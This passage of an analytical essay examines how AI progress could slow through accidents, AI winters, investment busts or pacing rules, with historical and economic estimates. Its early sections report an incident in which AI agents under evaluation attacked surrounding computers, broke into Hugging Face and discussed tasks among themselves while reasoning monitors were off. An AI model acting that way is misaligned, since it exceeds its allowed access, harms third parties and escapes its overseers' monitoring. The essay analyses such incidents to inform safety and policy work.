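Participants at a workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute imagined a best-case scenario. Terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, Interpol discovers the campaign, and the resulting outcry leads to a treaty that caps training runs and tracks AI chips. But in this scenario China is at least five years behind and joins the treaty because it would otherwise lose access to chips. China is now much closer than that, as Hugging Face's choice of a Chinese model for its own defence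 suggests.

*Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful about smaller events. Current AI systems are very good at some things and poor at others, so they may fail in alarming ways before they are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Slow progress would leave more time for such failures. The post claims only that high-profile warning shots are plausible enough to prepare for, not that they are likely. Elmore's objection is compatible with this, since she wants campaigners to win people over before an accident, which is also a kind of preparation.

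### Research to have ready

After an AI accident, the first people needed are investigators. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, conducted an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. OpenAI also examined its records and found that agents had mostly got into trouble on problems they couldn't solve. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. A possible remedy, then, is to train models to give up safely.

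Investigations like this need records of what the models did, tools for searching those records, and outsiders the company has agreed to give access. None of these is easy to arrange in the week after an accident. The monitors that read models' written reasoning weren't running on the evaluation. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

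Demonstrations that reproduce a failure let people test whether a proposed fix works. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks the computers around it during the same hacking tests. Giving the model the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in public could cut this rate more than a hundredfold. That could be read as good news about safeguards, or as evidence that companies should not test powerful models without them. Either reading weakens the case for a long slowdown, at least for this failure, so honest demonstrations won't always support the policy their builders prefer.

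Risk thresholds specify in advance which measurements should make a company stop and which should let it restart. In its September statement, OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which nobody outside the company can check. It has a more precise internal rule for the most severe alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Researchers could work out similar rules for whole training runs, such as a maximum rate of break-in attempts under a standard test. Without such a limit, a pause will probably end when the company loses patience.

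Draft rules matter because politicians will probably adopt something that already exists. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency coordinate any effort to contain it. California's SB 53 already sets a 24-hour reporting limit when there is an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

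A 24-hour reporting rule would have changed little in July if the 24 hours had started when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, since the company disclosed this publicly a day later. If they had started in late May, the government would have known more than a month before anyone attacked Hugging Face. Researchers therefore need to work out which early signs count as an incident. They also need to design rules that slow AI development, since a reporting rule only helps people notice incidents.

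OpenAI's first pause began in July, some of its work was slowly resuming by late August, and it paused again in September. Verification tools take the longest to develop. If political interest lasts six months and a reliable way to monitor AI chips takes two years to build, work that starts after the accident will finish a year and a half too late. Some work done in advance will go out of date sooner than the rest. A demonstration on a 2026 model may convince nobody in 2028, while a draft law or a chip monitor should stay useful for longer.

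The chain gives a rough estimate of what such preparation is worth. In the table, a moderate accident has about a 29% chance of getting through the first four steps. If prepared research raised the last factor from 10% to 15%, a slowdown would become about 1.4 percentage points more likely. If a six-month slowdown lowered the risk of catastrophe by 5 points, the research would lower it by about 0.07 points, or 0.7 of the units in the earlier examples. That is slightly more than the 0.6 that the agent foundations programme was worth at a 10% chance of a slowdown. The value would be much lower if six months achieved very little.

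### Working during an emergency pause

A pause after an accident is more urgent than one a company plans in calm conditions. In November, Anthropic could set out what it wanted to do with its six weeks. In July, OpenAI had to find out what had gone wrong, secure its systems and decide what would justify a restart, while losing money and research with every week of delay. Under that pressure, people mostly use methods they already have.

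Money and staff arrive faster after an accident. OpenAI moved people to security, safety and alignment, and put much more computing power into monitoring. But most of these resources stay inside the company and may go back to building more capable models once the pause ends. A planned slowdown could include funding for outside researchers for a fixed number of years, which suits work that takes more than a month to show results.

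Research after an accident also has a narrower focus. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their task because those were the failures it had just seen, though it acknowledges that future incidents may look different. In a calm slowdown, researchers could spend more time on failures that haven't happened yet and on theory that takes years to develop. After an accident, they would first have to persuade somebody that the next one will be different.

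## What past AI winters and investment crashes say about a future one

AI could also slow down because people stop paying for it. An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest fall sharply after a boom and take years to recover. Most histories count two, one in the mid-1970s and one in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026). In both, technical disappointment coincided with a loss of funding, so they are evidence about what happens when a scaling plateau and an investment bust occur together.

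### The first winter

The cuts began with machine translation. For about ten years the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had paid researchers to make computers translate Russian documents. In 1964 they set up a committee, ALPAC, to assess the results. It reported in November 1966 that nobody had achieved useful machine translation of general scientific text or was about to. The US Air Force's system needed so much human correction that a document took 109 days, while outside translators could finish one in 65.

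ALPAC also saw little need for machine translation. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month. Hutchins (1996) says the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years. A project at the University of Texas continued until 1975, and research in Europe and Japan kept advancing. The committee put past spending at $20 million, but Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more accurate because the committee's total included computer equipment and unrelated work.

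Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician with no expertise in AI, to review the field. In his report, published in 1973, he approved of factory automation and of computer models in psychology and neurology. He was much more dismissive of research into AI for its own sake, and wrote that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised".

The Council had its own reasons to want a critical review. Researchers in Edinburgh were pressing it to buy an American computer, according to Chilton Computing's *Lighthill 1973 Report*, and the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) mentions concerns about cost. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) found that the Council had given Lighthill direction before he reached his conclusions. British AI recovered only after another review in 1982, which led to a large government programme, Alvey.

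The American cuts had a political cause. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited military research funding to work with a "direct and apparent" military use. DARPA, the defence agency that funded most American AI research, therefore moved money from robotics to specific military projects. It also spent $3 million a year on speech recognition from 1971, but dropped a planned second five-year programme. One system, HARPY, may have met the original goals, but nobody had agreed in detail beforehand on how to test it.

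Historians disagree about how bad this was. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes sharp funding cuts in both countries. But the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* found that DARPA's AI funding for the three main centres, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, hardly fell, though the universities had to write more reports and show more practical results. The historian Thomas Haigh says the first winter never happened. Membership of SIGART, a professional group for AI researchers, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

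The first AI winter was probably a set of severe but local funding cuts, to machine translation, robotics, speech research and British AI, while the field as a whole kept growing. Membership nearly tripled in five years, although membership is a better measure of interest than of funding.

### The second winter

The boom of the 1980s came from expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules taken from interviews with human experts. The best-known one, XCON, configured orders for the computer maker DEC, which said XCON and a related system saved it over $40 million a year. Some start-ups sold similar software, and others sold Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the main programming language of AI.

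Governments also invested in AI. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer around AI. Partly in response, DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. Total US federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

Some researchers saw the danger early. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh and published in Communications of the ACM, recounts a 1984 conference panel at which Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years. In it, Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation would fail, start-ups would close, big companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to get funding. Haigh thinks this is more or less what happened.

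The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, because ordinary workstations from companies like Sun had become nearly as good and were much cheaper. Expert systems lasted a little longer. Companies had bought them to save on experts, but had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this, which few other companies could afford.

At the end of 1987, DARPA gave up on the self-driving vehicle meant to show what Strategic Computing could do, and it later moved the money to high-performance computing. Japan stopped funding the Fifth Generation project because the project had missed its goals, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018).

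Private AI funding fell before federal funding, which was still rising in 1988, a year after the Lisp machine market collapsed. Federal funding later fell more slowly. DARPA's annual budget for information sciences, which included its basic AI research, dropped from $35 million to $22 million between 1991 and 1996. The AI researcher James Hendler traces this winter partly to American funding cuts ten years earlier. According to *NLP Meets the World* (2025), he also argues that researchers "disowned" expert systems, which worked, and turned to topics where they had made less progress.

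AI's reputation took even longer to recover than its funding. *Between the Booms*, in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s.

Much of the work continued under other names. Companies began to call rule-based software "business logic". IBM's speech researchers, who trained statistical models on huge amounts of text, had never called their work AI. The number of AI-related patents issued each year in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though looser patent rules explain some of the increase.

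Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, also advanced during these years. In 1986, a paper in *Nature* showed how to train networks with several layers. Ten years later, a bank machine was using such a network to read the numbers on cheques. Most of this research took place outside the leading AI laboratories, in engineering and psychology departments and at companies, so the collapse of expert systems did it little direct harm.

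### How much the winters delayed AI

A winter that lasts ten years doesn't delay AI by ten years, because some research continues and computers keep improving. A rough estimate of the delay is

delay = length of the winter × share of effort lost × share of progress that depends on effort

The usual dates are 1974–1980 for the first AI winter and 1987–2000 for the second. The share of effort lost in each is a guess. For the second, the 37% fall in DARPA's information sciences budget suggests a figure near the top of the range.

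| Winter | Length | Effort lost | Delay if all progress depends on effort | Delay if half of it comes from better computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 years | 10–30% | 0.6–1.8 years | 0.3–0.9 years |
| Second | 13 years | 20–40% | 2.6–5.2 years | 1.3–2.6 years |

The history of speech recognition suggests that faster computers mattered a great deal. James and Janet Baker worked on DARPA's speech programme at Carnegie Mellon, then moved to IBM in 1975, where they wrote a program that took about an hour to recognise one sentence. If the sentence took four seconds to say, the program had to run 900 times as fast to keep up with a speaker, which is about ten doublings. At one doubling every two years, faster computers alone would have achieved this in about 20 years. In 1997, roughly on that schedule, the Bakers' company released software that could keep up with natural speech, even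 though DARPA had funded little speech research between 1976 and 1984.

This is only one technology. The 1997 software also had a vocabulary 23 times as large, so better methods must have helped too, and more funding might have produced them sooner.

A more basic problem with the estimates in the table is that they assume the lost effort would have gone to useful work. In the 1980s, most of it was going to expert systems, which turned out to be a dead end for general AI. Haigh argues that the loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ones. If so, the second winter may have caused no delay, or even made today's AI arrive sooner. But neural networks remained a small field until the 2010s, and a few hundred more researchers in the 1990s might have made them work years earlier. The second winter could have delayed AI by anywhere from zero to about ten years, and one to five years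 seems most likely.

### Two crashes that left infrastructure behind

Today's AI boom involves far more construction than either of the earlier ones, so railways and telecoms may be better comparisons.

In the 1840s, British investors rushed to buy shares in new railway companies. Share prices peaked in 1845 and had fallen by about two-thirds by 1850. Spending on construction kept rising until 1847, because investors had bought their shares in instalments and still owed much of the money. Annual spending then fell from about £44 million to around £10 million in the early 1850s, and didn't come close to its peak again until the mid-1860s. But the railway network still grew, from about 2,400 miles of open track at the end of 1845 to more than 6,000 five years later, and passenger numbers more than doubled.

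In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, expecting internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. American companies cut their annual investment from around $120 billion in 2000 to under $60 billion in 2003, and it took about two decades to pass $100 billion again, even without adjusting for inflation. WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002, and most of the new fibre lay unused. Internet traffic still roughly doubled each year, and online video later used the cheap capacity left by investors who had lost money.

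In both crashes, investment took 15 to 20 years to recover, while use of the technology barely paused. In an AI crash, companies might likewise build far fewer data centres while people kept using existing models. But the crash would leave less behind, because AI chips, like Lisp machines, are out of date within a few years, whereas a railway tunnel can last for more than a century. The data centres' buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips, and trained models cost almost nothing to store.

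The railway crash also shows that a loss of confidence can take effect slowly. If AI companies have already signed contracts for several years of construction, a market crash in 2027 might not reduce the supply of new computing power until 2029. Many of the forecasts in the first section put superintelligence before 2029.

### A crude yearly rate

AI became a field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Two winters in the 70 years since then is a rate of 2/70, or about 2.9% a year. If that rate is constant, the chance that at least one winter begins in the next *n* years is

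1 − (1 − 2/70)ⁿ

which gives 8% for three years and 25% for ten. The answer depends on what counts as a winter:

| Winters counted | Yearly rate | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (Haigh's view) | 1.4% | 4% | 13% |
| Two (the usual count) | 2.9% | 8% | 25% |
| Three (counting machine translation separately) | 4.3% | 12% | 35% |

A new winter can't begin during an old one, so it may be fairer to leave out the 19 winter years. Two winters in the remaining 51 years is a rate of 3.9% a year.

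The small number of past winters creates more uncertainty than any of these choices. Even if everyone agreed that there have been two, that is too few to estimate the yearly rate precisely. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35% to 10% a year, which puts the chance of a winter beginning within ten years between 3% and about 66%.

Another approach is to count booms instead of years. Garvy (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, points out that AI's booms "have always been followed by busts", which had happened twice. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one success and one failure to the record. It gives a chance of (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75%, that the present boom also ends in a bust. The rule doesn't estimate when, which matters because a bust after superintelligence would be too late to help research that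 depends on a slowdown. The first boom lasted almost 20 years and the second about seven, while the present one began around 2012.

### Does the record apply to today's industry?

Another winter is probably less likely than this record suggests. In the 1960s and 1970s, a few government agencies paid for most AI research, so one critical report or one amendment in Congress could do great damage. Today's AI companies have many private investors and large revenues. ALPAC found that hardly anyone needed machine translation, but more than a billion people now use AI, and a critic like Lighthill would find it very hard to persuade them that it doesn't work.

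The second winter is harder to dismiss because it hit an industry that, like today's, had private investors and paying customers. XCON saved DEC a lot of money, but the market still collapsed once other companies found they couldn't get the same results at a reasonable cost. However, expert systems needed more staff as they gained rules, while current models can do much of their own maintenance and are becoming cheaper to run.

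Revenue and users do more to keep AI in use than to keep investors funding it. Railways and internet companies had millions of satisfied customers when their investors lost money. Those investors had paid for growth that didn't come quickly enough, and the same could happen with AI even if its revenue keeps rising. Frontier progress depends on building more computing power each year, so such a crash could slow AI without anything like an AI winter.

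A full winter and a fall in investment therefore need separate estimates. For a full winter, in which people lose faith in AI itself, the historical rate of about 3% a year is probably too high, and 1% seems more reasonable for an industry this useful. A fall of half or more in investment is more likely than that, but the railway and telecom crashes can't be used to estimate how much more likely, because those industries were chosen only because they crashed. An estimate would have to start from how much AI companies are spending now and how soon their investors expect to be paid back.

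## How likely technical limits or a loss of funding are to slow AI now

In past AI winters, technical disappointment and a loss of funding happened together. But investors could also leave while models are still improving quickly, or keep funding AI while progress stalls. As of December 2026, there is little sign of a scaling plateau and somewhat more sign of funding trouble.

### What could run short

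AI companies improve their models with computing power, data, better algorithms and research labour, some of it now done by AI systems. Money and construction time limit computing power. Good human text is also limited, so companies increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers.

Progress in algorithms depends partly on computing power because, as Erdil argues, some ideas only work well in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A design called mixture of experts might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If training runs stopped growing, researchers would lose such gains. Davidson guesses that the loss would be small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic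 progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

Research labour could run into the same limit if AI researchers had more ideas than they had the computing power to test. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) notes that extra labour has already made progress about twice as fast without hitting this limit. That rules out the most pessimistic views, but the limit could still matter later.

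A company that runs short of one input can often rely more on another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models still became far more capable, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149. So one method can stall for years without AI as a whole reaching a plateau.

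The estimate below covers both scaling plateaus and slowdowns that happen because companies can't get more computing power. The second kind isn't strictly a plateau, but it would also give slow research more time.

### Bigger projects take longer to build

The best argument for expecting a slowdown soon, from the research group Epoch AI, is that larger investments take longer to carry out. A company can buy up to $1 billion worth of chips in about six months. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory, which a $300 billion investment might require, takes four to five. Investors are also unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They fund one step and wait to see whether the new models earn enough before funding the next, so longer construction times delay every later decision.

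Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds about a year to this wait. In 2025 OpenAI probably had a little over $15 billion worth of computing power, and its stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace the stock would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that until around 2035.

Five years may seem a lot, since the stock would grow less than a hundredfold. But the delays add up. Growth of 2.2 times is about a third of the way to a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each round of growth takes about four months longer than the one before:

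| Round of growth | Stock afterwards | Finished if every round takes a year | Finished if each round takes four months longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 billion | 2026 | Late 2026 |
| 2 | $73 billion | 2027 | 2028 |
| 3 | $160 billion | 2028 | 2030 |
| 4 | $350 billion | 2029 | Late 2032 |
| 5 | $770 billion | 2030 | 2035 |

Epoch AI also considers it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months. The fifth round would then end in about 2032.

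Companies can hide such a slowdown for a while by using a larger share of their computing power for training. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). Suppose a company uses 10% of its computing power for training, and its total grows 2.2-fold a year. To keep training compute growing fivefold a year, it would need 23% of the total after one year, 52% after two, and more than 100% after three.

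The argument has weaknesses, some of which Epoch AI points out. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a government determined to win could pay for much more construction in advance. In a November 2026 update, Epoch AI found that growth in training compute, training costs and data-centre power appears set to continue through 2030. Growth in computing power will probably slow at some point, but many forecasts put superintelligence before 2030.

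### What the new pretraining data show

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist released data on how its pretraining has progressed since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should all track log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next, then averaging the results. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right word a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a 60% chance would score 0.51.

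*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that OpenAI's best model gave to the right answer used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

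Raschka thinks the data confirm that pretraining has not reached a plateau. That seems right for 2026, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's models have kept improving on the same measure. But the faster pace may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous gw, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, in which case the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up.

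Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape comes from OpenAI's method of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used little test data. Two broader capability indices show no similar jump, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that some models use long outputs better than others, a difference that log-perplexity doesn't measure.

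Reinforcement learning may also have given each company a one-time boost. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company has doubled its speed twice, so Anthropic may just have made the same gain later. If so, progress could fall back to its earlier pace once these gains run out. That would be a real slowdown, but AI would still be improving.

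### Forecasters have mostly expected too little

Recent forecasts have often underestimated AI progress, which is a reason for caution about predicting a plateau. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. In August 2025, he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

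Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the new trend and the old one. People who expect a plateau only because the present pace looks too fast to last may be repeating his mistake.

But all these misses come from the same short period of fast progress, so they are closer to one surprise than to many. Some other forecasts were too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI was moving at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July.

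Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. Suppose a plateau means a rise of less than 7 points a year for at least a year, beginning by the end of 2029 and before superintelligence. The chance that growth in computing power slows sharply by then is perhaps 40% to 60%, given how long large projects take. Better algorithms, AI labour and reinforcement learning made up for nearly three years of stalled pretraining, so the chance that they then fail to make up for slower growth in computing power is perhaps 25% to 35%. Multiplying these gives roughly a 10% to 20% chance of a plateau.

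### Why investors are nervous

OpenAI had about $50 billion in annualised revenue at the end of November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target. If revenue had grown as fast as OpenAI's computing power grew in 2025, it would have risen about 14% in those two months.

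Some of OpenAI's customers may have moved to Anthropic, which was earning around $65 billion a year in September by Todd's figures. That brings the two companies' combined total to about $115 billion, which is more than superforecasters had expected by the end of the year but far below the $225 billion that Todd predicted for all frontier AI companies.

Costs have grown quickly too. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was spending roughly $13 billion a year on computing power in mid-2025, about twice as much as a year earlier. At that growth rate, it would be spending about $40 billion a year now and almost $90 billion by late 2027. OpenAI could not pay for that from its present revenue, so it depends on rapid revenue growth or outside funding.

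Share prices began to fall in October. The Straits Times' *'All of this is going to pass'* (2026) reported that shares in Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had dropped on seven of the previous eight trading days because investors doubted that AI spending could last. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then resigned on November 12 over a scandal and returned 11 days later after President Trump intervened, which *Duel of the Market Fates* (Siegler, 2026) calls "the Jensen Huang affair". Nvidia's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion in one day, but soon began to fall again.

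By November 25, Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in value since its October peak (Bomey 2026, *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades*). The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy share index, was nearly 15% below its high. Xinhua reported that on December 4 Nvidia fell another 7.8% and the cloud company Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years.

Some of this has little to do with demand for AI. The credit rating firm S&P Global, for instance, warned that it might downgrade Nvidia because it was worried about the board's independence and the company's reliance on one person. A 15% fall is also small compared with the British railway crash, in which shares lost about two-thirds of their value. Companies were also still building, and Bomey notes that business investment helped the American economy grow at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. Still, even before Huang resigned,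 investors doubted that AI spending would pay off, and his return didn't reassure them for long.

Debt could turn these doubts into a crash. Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips, and Siegler worries that some of these customers could be unable to manage their debts if it makes fewer such deals. The largest companies are profitable enough to cope, but smaller ones that rent out AI chips may not be. Borrowing is also expensive. Even the US government pays about 5% on ten-year debt, and traders see a roughly 95% chance that the Federal Reserve will raise interest rates again in December.

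Selling shares to the public may not be an easy way to raise money either. Anthropic's shares are trading below their IPO price, which gives OpenAI a financial reason to delay its own IPO, in addition to the safety reason Altman gave.

### How much revenue would have to fall short

Investment can drop much faster than revenue because companies buy new chips mainly to grow. To take invented numbers, suppose AI companies have $100 billion worth of chips and must replace a fifth of them each year. They expect revenue to grow 2.2-fold and want their stock of chips to grow just as fast. They therefore plan to buy $120 billion worth for growth and $20 billion worth as replacements. If revenue falls short, they buy only enough to match it:

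| Growth in revenue | Shortfall from the plan | Chips bought | Cut from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120% | None | $140 billion | None |
| 76% | 20% | $96 billion | 31% |
| 50% | 32% | $70 billion | 50% |
| 12% | 49% | $32 billion | 77% |
| 0% | 55% | $20 billion | 86% |

A shortfall of about a third is enough to halve planned chip purchases to about $70 billion, but the plan was for a large increase. If the stock of chips also grew 2.2-fold last year, companies bought about $64 billion worth that year, so $70 billion would still be slightly more. Purchases would fall to half of last year's level only if revenue growth dropped to about 12%.

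By this calculation, OpenAI's 20% shortfall would slow the growth of investment without causing a bust, but a year without growth across the whole industry would cause a severe one. A bust could come sooner if investors cut funding because they expect revenue to stall, or if companies with large debts have to stop buying chips altogether. But signed contracts could keep construction going for a while, and Trump's intervention at Nvidia suggests that the government might try to rescue the industry.

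### How a plateau and a bust affect each other

Investors are paying for better models that they expect to earn much more than today's, so a plateau would make a bust far more likely. A bust would leave researchers with fewer computers for experiments, which would slow progress and might frighten investors further. That slowdown would be an effect of the bust, so it shouldn't count as a separate plateau.

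In the table, a bust means that yearly AI investment falls by at least half, starting by the end of 2029 and before superintelligence. The chances of a bust with and without a plateau are judgements. The last three rows follow from the first three.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Bust, if there is a plateau | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Bust, if there is no plateau | 10% | 15% | 20% |
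| Bust overall | 14% | 22% | 30% |
| Both | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| At least one | 19% | 28% | 36% |

For the middle column, the overall chance of a bust is 15% × 60% + 85% × 15%, or about 22%. The chance of at least one of the two is 15% + 22% − 9%, or 28%.

If a plateau and a bust were independent, the chance of both would be 3% and the chance of at least one would be about 34%. Because they are linked, the chance of at least one is lower, but the chance of both is almost three times as high. This may benefit research that needs many years, because AI winters have come from the two together.

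These figures cover about three years. A 28% chance over three years is about 10% a year, so someone who expects superintelligence within a year should use a figure closer to 10%.

### What would change these estimates by the end of 2028

The clearest sign of a plateau would be a year in which Epoch AI's index rises by less than 7 points. Log-perplexity might give an earlier warning. If OpenAI's score again fell by only about 0.02 a year, gw's explanation would look right, although reinforcement learning could still keep progress going.

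Gains in areas that companies haven't trained for would be evidence against a plateau. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If progress sped up there too, the recent gains would look less like a one-time jump.

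A sharp fall in the price of renting AI chips would be evidence of a bust, because it would suggest that companies have built too much computing capacity. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price should rise if algorithms are improving quickly compared with the supply of chips. Other signs of a bust would be cancelled data centres, or OpenAI accepting new investment at well below its last valuation of $1.25 trillion.

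OpenAI's revenue may be the easiest of these to follow. If it stayed near $50 billion until mid-2027, and that were four times as likely with a bust coming as without one, the odds of a bust would rise from 22:78 to 88:78, a probability of about 53%. If revenue instead doubled by the end of 2027, and that were three times as likely without a bust coming as with one, the probability would fall to about 9%.

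## How long each kind of slowdown would delay advanced AI

Slow research benefits from a slowdown only if advanced AI arrives later as a result, and the length of a pause is a poor guide to how much later that is. The effective delay is the time by which a slowdown postpones a given capability. As a first approximation,

effective delay = length of the measure × share of progress it stops − catch-up growth

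Catch-up growth is unusually fast progress after a slowdown ends. Suppose governments cap training for two years, which halves the speed of progress. When the cap ends, AI is a year behind where it would have been. If companies then make up four months of that, the effective delay is eight months, a third of the length of the cap.

The formula assumes that progress would otherwise be steady. If AI systems speed up AI research, holding them back early also slows the later work they would have helped with, so a short measure can delay advanced AI by longer than the measure lasts.

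### Delayed training runs and waiting periods

In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, about 6% of the six weeks. The effect is small because the delayed run will start with better algorithms, and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even twice the estimate would be less than a week.

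The project expects more from waiting periods before a company uses a new model to build the next ones. It estimated how much they would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would fully automate AI research, and "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate nearly all white-collar work:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
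|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the project's latest model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They say the delay is so short because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

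The total delay is still longer than a single wait because the wait applies again to every new model. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that each new model makes research twice as fast as the one before. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 30 days with the new one, so they lose 30 days. Over four generations, they lose 120 days.

These estimates are uncertain, and some rest on generous assumptions. The 60–90 day figures assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day figures assume that companies keep waiting throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, but Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment. Lifland also notes that the medians come from wide distributions.

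Amodei hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two. If the delay stays about twice as long as the wait, a one-year delay would need a wait of about six months. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests nine months. A long wait would also have the most effect if AI research were accelerating quickly, which is when extra time would be hardest to get any other way.

### What happens when companies have less computing power

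Governments could also limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping it at 15% of each company's total, compared with 64% in their example of how a company might divide its computing power. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI research rapidly speeds itself up, by about a year.

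A cap slows progress as soon as it starts, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does more of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) slightly favour caps but would ideally combine the two.

Whether more safety research delays advanced AI depends on where the computing power for it comes from. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), new capabilities arrive later if companies take that computing power from capability research, but not if they take it from customers. A rule that makes companies do much more safety research could therefore cause no delay.

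Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied what would happen if computing power simply grew more slowly. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, where length means how long a task takes a skilled person. At 50% reliability, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two parts:

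time horizon = F(A × C)

long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

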